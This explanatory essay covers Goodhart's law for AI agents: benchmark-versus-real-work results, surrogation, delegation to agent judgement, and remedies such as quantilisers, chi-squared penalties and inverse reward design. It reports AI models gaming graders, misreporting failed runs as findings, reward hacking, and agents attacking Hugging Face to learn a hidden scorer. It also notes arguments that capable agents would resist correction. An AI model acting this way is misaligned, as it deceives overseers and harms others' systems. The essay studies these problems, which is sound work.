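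Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, has compared models' benchmark results with their performance on its own work. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how these two and four other models did on real tasks from Epoch, graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard on any task.

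A principal choosing between the two models by their index scores would have had no reason to prefer either. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch*, an account of an earlier round of the same project, that benchmarks tend to cover work that is easy to grade. An index that separates weak models from strong ones can also be a poor guide to the order of the strongest, much as a correlation can vanish among the top scorers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, suggests a more specific cause in his review *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but bad at working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, but it fits the gap Epoch measured.

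In the earlier round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A housing agent could make the same kind of mistake by reporting that the city has very few empty homes after failing to find any records of them.

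Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% doesn't mean the work is nearly two-thirds automated. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In the November round, models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a director can't rely on the same model to judge whether its report is good enough.

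This supports Christiano's premise that AI is better at goals that are easy to measure. To show that the gap is growing, Epoch would need similar results over several years. The results also come from only a few tasks at one organisation, and AI can already do some of that work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one attempt, and in November two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

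### When the principal forgets the goal

People can repair a proxy only while they remember what it stood for. The management researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler introduced the term *surrogation* for this forgetting, as when a manager who has to raise customer satisfaction starts to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. In their experiments, managers followed the measure even when this worked against the strategy it represented. Bonuses strengthened the effect, but it persisted when the researchers removed the bonus, and even when chasing the measure cost the managers money, so greed can't be the whole explanation. Choi and colleagues suggest that people replace a difficult, abstract question with an easier, concrete one without noticing. Tayler and others later found that showing managers a measure can be enough to cause surrogation.

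The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a more drastic change called *value capture*. A person whose values are rich and hard to state enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and starts to pursue that version instead. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about steps. Value capture changes what the person wants, whereas surrogation is a manager's false belief about what the measure represents.

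A council could have this problem even with a good housing report. Suppose the agent settles on a shortage of 14,000 homes, the council publishes the number every year, and everyone is pleased when it falls to 6,000 five years later. The number would fall by the same amount if nobody built a home but 7,600 households gave up and left the city. The remaining 201,400 households would need 212,000 homes (201,400/0.95), only 6,000 more than the city has. A director who still remembered that the aim was to let people live in the city would see the problem at once.

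Some research on surrogation suggests ways to resist it. Paying managers on several measures instead of one reduces the extra surrogation that bonuses cause. Managers who help choose a strategy are less prone to surrogation than those who only discuss it, and asking people to explain their decisions in words also helps. These findings make complete delegation less attractive, because a director who lets the agent choose the definition misses the involvement that seems to protect people. However, a study of 27 managers found that executives sometimes deliberately encourage surrogation, and that well-chosen targets may help staff who only have to carry out a strategy.

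### Judgement in place of exact instructions

Even a long brief has gaps, so developers increasingly want models to use judgement. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that faithfulness is the foundation and requires models to understand what people intend and value instead of just following instructions literally.

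Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the document in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. The housing agent could do the same. If the department's earlier reports assumed that 5% of homes should be vacant, the agent could use that figure, say so on the first page, and show what the shortage would be under other definitions. The director could then check the assumption in a minute instead of half a day.

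The Spec also covers the director's likely bias. Users can ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz welcomes the spec's longer discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings if it can, and when the user might not endorse the request on reflection, it should check. But Mowshowitz finds many of the new examples too obvious to help with hard cases, and notes that the spec's five values often conflict. Like a list of criteria without weights, a list of values doesn't specify how to trade one off against another. Being candid about uncertainty and being useful to a council that has to vote on Tuesday are both good aims, and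 the director may need to say how much of one to give up for the other.

The agent can ask the director clarifying questions. A question is worth asking if the chance of guessing wrong, multiplied by the time a wrong guess would waste, is greater than the time needed to answer. If the wrong definition would waste 16 hours and the director needs five minutes to reply, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 5/960, or about 0.5%. Dozens of questions would pass that test, and a busy director would answer the last ones carelessly, so the agent should start with those that affect the report most.

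Asking questions works only when the agent realises that it is guessing and the director can put the answer into words. For criteria that are hard to describe, such as tone, the agent would probably get a more useful response by showing the director two sample opening pages than by asking a question.

Anthropic gave similar advice when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, as Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It suggested that users let the model interview them to work out the specification, and that they consider removing old instructions, which were often too prescriptive for the new model. It also told them to supply success criteria so the model could check its own results. The interview helps the model learn what the user intends, but the success criteria are still a proxy for that intention, and an agent that works overnight to satisfy them can find ways to do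 so without doing what the user wanted.

Short briefs can work well. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the owner's time each month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Nobody had specified these steps. But sales would eventually show whether the business met its earnings target, and the housing director has no comparable test.

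### What has to be trusted instead

A director who relies on a checklist has to trust that it covers what matters and was applied correctly, while relying on the agent's judgement means trusting that the agent understands the department's aims, acts on them where nobody will check and is honest about its assumptions. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model, OpenAI told users they could delegate tasks to it with more confidence and trust its judgement, and described a new test based on the Hugging Face incident. Such a test is useful evidence, but a model that pays close attention to graders may do well on it for that reason alone. For the same reason, accurate footnotes are weak evidence that the agent took equal care over the parts of the report that the director can't check.

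A political objection also applies, even if the agent's judgement is excellent. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quotes Joshua Achiam, who has worked at OpenAI, as arguing that the constitution Anthropic wrote to guide Claude could give the model a great deal of authority, "maybe even a mandate", to make complex ethical decisions about human institutions. A small example is whether adult children who live with their parents count towards a housing shortage. An agent that settles this without telling the council has taken a decision that belongs to the council. If several hundred cities use the same model, they may all get the same answer, whereas several hundred consultants would have disagreed and drawn attention to the choice.

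This is a reason for the director to keep some decisions while delegating the rest, including minor choices such as chart colours. The director can define a shortage, rule out the rail yard and decide which groups' interests the report must consider in less than an hour. If the agent makes those choices without saying so, they are hard to detect in the finished report. Collecting records, calculating and drafting take far longer, and readers are more likely to be able to spot mistakes in that work.

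## Limiting the harm of an imperfect measure

A principal who keeps the most important decisions still has to give the agent some goal for the rest of the work, and that goal will be wrong in some way. Several remedies start from this assumption and limit the damage the error can do. Most come with a guarantee that holds only if the principal already knows something about the true objective or about what normally happens.

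### Stopping early

The proxy and the true value often rise together before overoptimisation begins, so a developer could try to stop optimising in time. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use geometry to explain when to stop. They represent each way an agent can behave as a point, whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. All the possible points form a shape with flat sides. Each reward function corresponds to the direction in which its reward rises fastest, and the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures how much the two rewards differ.

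Suppose a delivery robot divides its effort between speed *x* and care *y*, with *x* + *y* at most 1. The proxy is 2*x* + *y* and the true value is *x* + 2*y*, so their directions are 37° apart. Starting from zero, the quickest way to raise the proxy is to add two units of speed for each unit of care, which also raises the true value. At *x* = 2/3 and *y* = 1/3, the robot has no effort left and can raise the proxy only by replacing care with speed. If it replaces all the care, the proxy rises from 1.67 to 2 and the true value falls from 1.33 to 1. In general, overoptimisation starts when the path reaches the limit of what is possible and turns so far from the true direction that the true value falls.

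The stopping rule requires an upper limit *θ* on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A step at an angle *φ* to the proxy's direction can't lower any reward within *θ* of the proxy as long as *φ* + *θ* is at most 90°. This is the same as requiring cos *φ* to be at least sin *θ*, where cos *φ* is the proxy's gain per unit of distance as a share of the largest possible gain. The developer can therefore watch the proxy alone and stop when this share falls below sin *θ*. For the robot, *θ* is 37° and sin *θ* is 0.6. The share drops from 1 to 0.32 when the effort runs out, so the rule stops the robot at the right moment.

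The rule would stop the robot at the same point if the true value were 3*x* + 2*y*, which is only 7° from the proxy. In that case, continuing would raise the true value from 2.67 to 3. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

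The 19.3% depends on which worlds and rewards the researchers sampled, so it isn't an estimate for language models. They had also built both rewards themselves, so they could calculate the angle between them. If a developer sets the limit too high, training merely stops too soon, but a limit that is too low can give a result as bad as having no rule. The researchers recommend the method mainly where avoiding overoptimisation is essential.

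### Choosing at random from the better options

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's proposal for software that optimises only mildly. It illustrates the problem with a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if that causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a *quantiliser*, starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as human traders' plans. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the best fraction *q*.

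With *q* = 0.01, only plans in the top 1% can be chosen, and each becomes 1/*q* = 100 times as likely as before, so expected harm is at most 100 times its ordinary level. If one ordinary plan in a million causes a crash that costs $1 billion, ordinary expected harm is $1,000 per plan. The quantiliser's expected harm is at most $100,000 per plan, even if the crash plan has the highest expected profit. A system that maximised expected profit would then choose the crash plan every time.

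The guarantee is weak when the harmful option is fairly common. In Gans's example, where 2% of a language model's ordinary outputs are high-scoring hacks, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.5 would produce a hack 4% of the time and a good answer otherwise. Its average true quality would be 0.88, better than best-of-*n* sampling's peak of 0.84. The average falls to 0.80 with *q* = 0.1, and to 0.4 with *q* = 0.01, when every output is a hack. A developer who doesn't know how common hacks are can't tell which *q* is safe.

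Long tasks are also a problem. If a quantiliser chooses each of 20 steps separately with *q* = 0.5, some sequences of steps can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as they would otherwise be. To keep the original guarantee, it would have to choose between whole plans, and there are far more plans than single steps to sample and rank.

The limit applies to brilliant plans as well as terrible ones. If one in a billion ordinary research plans would cure a disease, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 has at most a one in ten million chance of choosing such a plan. How to train a quantiliser is also an open problem, according to a reply in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter.

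### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Chatbot developers already use a milder version of this idea. During training, they reduce the reward by a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the new model and the original. Gao and colleagues found that this worked no better than stopping training early, and it can fail when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed.

*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and others, changes the penalty in two ways. The usual one compares how likely the two models are to take each action in a given situation. But a small change in actions can lead to very different situations, as when a driver takes one wrong turning and ends up on the wrong side of a motorway. The new penalty therefore compares how often each system ends up in a situation and takes a given action there. It also replaces KL with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. If *μ*₀ is how often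 the reference system does something and *μ* is how often the new one does, the two measures are

KL = Σ *μ* ln(*μ*/*μ*₀) and χ² = Σ *μ*²/*μ*₀ − 1.

The difference matters most for things the reference system hardly ever does. Suppose one new system increases the frequency of a behaviour from 10% in the reference system to 20%, and another increases the frequency of a different behaviour from one in a million to 1%. KL is 0.04 for the first change and 0.08 for the second. The square root of χ², which the method uses as its penalty, is 0.33 for the first and 10 for the second. The χ² penalty therefore strongly discourages rare tricks while allowing moderate changes in common behaviour.

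In return, the method guarantees a minimum gain in true reward. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r* under the reference behaviour, and we measure both in standard deviations from their averages there. The true reward is then *r* times the proxy plus √(1 − *r*²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If a new system raises the average proxy by *p*, the remainder can fall by at most √(χ² − *p*²). The gain in true reward is therefore at least

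*rp* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *p*²).

If *r* = 0.8, *p* = 1 and χ² = 2, the true reward rises by at least 0.2. If χ² is 5 instead, the lower bound is −0.4, so the true reward might fall.

This exact form comes from Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. The original method leaves out the *p*² and is slightly more pessimistic. In its experiments, comparing situations and actions led to a higher true reward than the standard penalty in every environment, and χ² often did better than KL. But Liu and colleagues point out that the penalty's strength was chosen by looking at the true reward, which a developer normally can't do.

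### Planning for the worst plausible objective

Liu and colleagues use the formula itself as the training target. They train the system to do as well as possible under whichever reward function is worst for it, out of all those that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their five tasks came from earlier research on reward hacking. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy rewards speed when the aim is a short commute, and in the pandemic task it leaves out political costs. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

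| Task | Reference behaviour | χ² penalty | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

Worst-case training beat the reference every time but did worse than the χ² penalty on three of the five tasks. That trade-off is reasonable if it protects against a much worse result on the true objective, and by the researchers' measure it does. In traffic, the worst-case score was −268, compared with about −51,300 for the χ² penalty at a matching setting.

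Copying the reference exactly would score 0 by this measure, because *p* and χ² would both be 0, but the systems trained for the worst case scored below 0 on all four tasks other than the language model. Training had therefore not found the best worst-case solution, and the theorem did not guarantee the improvements in the table.

The results also depend heavily on the assumed correlation. The researchers tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 on each of those four tasks, and only 13 of the 36 resulting systems had a higher true reward than the reference. In the traffic task, only 0.3 and 0.4 beat the reference. Too low a value makes the system guard against absurd objectives, and too high a value makes it rely too much on the proxy. It is encouraging that the researchers chose their settings using worst-case scores rather than the true reward, but they say there is no principled way to choose.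 They suggest estimating the correlation from a sample of cases where the true reward is known.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many absurd objectives. It had the best score in the pandemic task, −9.9. Its advantage in the worst case shrank when the true reward could include features it had not trained with, as an unmentioned criterion would be.

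### Treating the stated goal as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind, so a system could treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) illustrates this with Alice, who is programming a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Alice tests the reward on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot then has to work somewhere with lava, which she never considered.

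Rob starts with a range of possible true rewards and asks how likely Alice would have been to write this proxy if each were the real one. By Bayes' rule,

P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward, test maps) × P(true reward).

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the main assumption that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the environment where they test them. A proxy that sent Rob across the grass would have done badly on the test maps, so Rob can infer that Alice dislikes grass. But no value for lava would have made any difference there, so Rob remains as uncertain about lava as before.

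Uncertainty alone doesn't keep Rob out of the lava. Suppose a shortcut across it saves 4 points of travel time, and crossing it might be worth −10, 0 or 10, all equally likely. The crossing is worth 0 on average, so the shortcut's expected total is 4, and a robot that maximised that total would take it. A robot that plans for the worst case would score the shortcut at −6 and go round. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan this cautiously, such as maximising the worst-case reward for each place or for the whole route, or comparing each place with a familiar baseline.

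In the experiments, Rob avoided the lava even when he had no feature for recognising it and had to work from raw observations. The same caution would make him avoid a new bridge, because he can't tell whether something new is harmless or dangerous. A housing agent this cautious would have to ask questions constantly or do very little, because almost every document contains something new to it.

The method also assumes that the designer tested the reward properly. A school district may have bought its test because it was cheap, and a system that assumed careful testing would infer too much from that choice. The system also can't learn the true objective if it isn't among the possibilities it starts with, however much evidence it gets.

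### Measures that are harder to game

A principal can also make the measure harder to game. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim recommends first imagining how people would game it. Adding requirements to prevent gaming can go too far, however. A school that counts classroom hours might notice that teachers are neglecting lesson planning and require planning hours as well, then hours of consultation with colleagues, until teachers have no freedom left to decide what helps their pupils.

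Using several measures can help because a score gives no weight to anything it leaves out. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, art and science count for nothing, and adding even a rough measure of them reduces the pressure to drop them. But extra measures add little protection if people can game them all in the same way, as when a school that cheats on tests is tested in more subjects.

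Keeping the measure secret, choosing part of it after the work is done or setting its weights at random makes gaming less rewarding. Rubric Dropout is a version of the random method for language models. Manheim warns that all three can seem unfair, and that choosing afterwards gives whoever chooses an opportunity for corruption. A secret measure also becomes easier to guess as people see who gets rewarded. This probably happens faster in reinforcement learning, where a system may receive thousands of rewards from the same hidden measure. A hidden check stays informative for longer if developers never train on its results. Even then, secrecy can prompt harmful behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to find out how a hidden scorer worked.

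The organisation could also ask for a good enough score instead of the highest possible one. A salesperson who gets a fixed bonus for reaching a target has less reason to pester customers after reaching it. However, limits tend to become targets. Manheim gives the example of a cap on airline crews' working hours. Airlines now try to schedule crews as close to the cap as they can, and some crews may be more overworked than before.

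### Narrow systems with simpler metrics

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, blames the Hugging Face incident on companies repeatedly adjusting one general model to score well on coding, law, mathematics and user approval. He suspects that each round overfits the model to a metric and distorts its behaviour elsewhere, but says it is impossible to know. He proposes simplifying the metrics so that they are harder to game, and confining models to narrow tasks with carefully calibrated metrics. The version in The Korea Times, *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), gives the example of a model optimised and used only for legal work. Optimising it for a legal metric shouldn't then cause trouble in other kinds of work.

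Two Anthropic experiments give some support to the worry that cheating spreads beyond the original task. So does the toy model in *Physics of RL*, in which varied training favours reward-seeking. Narrow training would still teach tricks, but more of them would be useless outside the task.

The case for simpler metrics is much weaker. Sahoo and Shenk's legal model was narrow and its reward formula was simple, but the model mostly stopped giving answers. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, the simplest proxy, revenue alone, led to the worst outcome. A simple metric is easier to inspect, but it usually leaves out more. The careful calibration Acemoglu calls for partly addresses this, but calibrating a metric for legal work requires knowing what good legal work is, which is the original problem on a smaller scale.

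Making a system narrow helps mainly by limiting what it can do when it games its metric. A legal model that can only draft documents can't attack another company's computers. This protection depends on restricting the system's access and permissions, so a narrow application built on a general model doesn't have it automatically. Narrowness also makes some work harder. A report on a housing shortage needs law, statistics, economics and clear writing, and somebody has to combine what the separate systems produce.

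### What each remedy has to know

None of these remedies requires a full description of the true objective, but they all require some information about it or about ordinary behaviour.

| Remedy | What the principal must know | What happens if this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | A limit on the angle between proxy and true reward | If the limit is too low, overoptimisation returns |
| Quantiliser | How harmful ordinary actions are | Harm can be 1/*q* times a figure that was already too high |
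| χ² penalty | A reference system that behaves acceptably, and its correlation between proxy and true reward | The system stays close to bad behaviour, or moves too far from good behaviour |
| Worst-case training | The same reference and correlation | It guards against the wrong objectives |
| Inverse reward design | A range that includes the true objective, and how the designer tested the proxy | The system becomes confident about the wrong goal |
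| Better metrics | Which criteria are missing and how people might game the rest | Gaming moves to whatever nobody thought of |
| Narrow systems | That the harm will stay within the domain | Harm spreads where nobody is measuring it |

The quantiliser requires the least knowledge of what people want, because records of past accidents may be enough to estimate ordinary harm. But records can't show the danger of an action that nobody has been able to take. Early stopping and the correlation methods usually need a sample of reliable judgements of the true reward, which is easier to get for a chatbot's answer than for a housing policy.

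### Whether optimisation itself needs a limit

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers of general-purpose AI can't know in advance at what point optimising a proxy will start to do harm. Whether more optimisation eventually does harm depends largely on whether the proxy's errors have heavier tails than the true value, and nobody can measure those errors because nobody can write down the true goal. According to the paper, harmful overoptimisation is the likely default, and capable agents would then resist correction. It concludes that developers need to limit optimisation, either by stopping training early with a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

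The evidence for that default is mixed. True reward fell in about a fifth of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, which used small environments without capable agents. Developers can also sometimes predict when further optimization will start to do harm. Gao and colleagues' best-of-*n* formula held far beyond the data they based it on, although they needed a stand-in for the true objective to find it. A developer with a good reference judge can also go back to the best saved version of a model.

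Restricting the language model's capacity may be a poor way to set the limit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the size of the reward model affected where the peak fell much more than the size of the language model did. If the same holds elsewhere, a developer would do better to improve the reward model than to shrink the language model.

The argument also has an internal problem, because if nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can tell whether a safety margin is wide enough. A limit chosen without that information might take effect too late to prevent harm, or so early that the system is useless. The argument gives a good reason to be cautious, but the size of the limit has to be based on something else, such as a reference judge or a record of ordinary harm.

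The case for a limit is strongest when no reference judge can recognise the failure and the damage is permanent. If a chatbot's answers get worse, its developer can restore an earlier version, but restoring an earlier version of an agent wouldn't undo what it had already done to someone else's computers.
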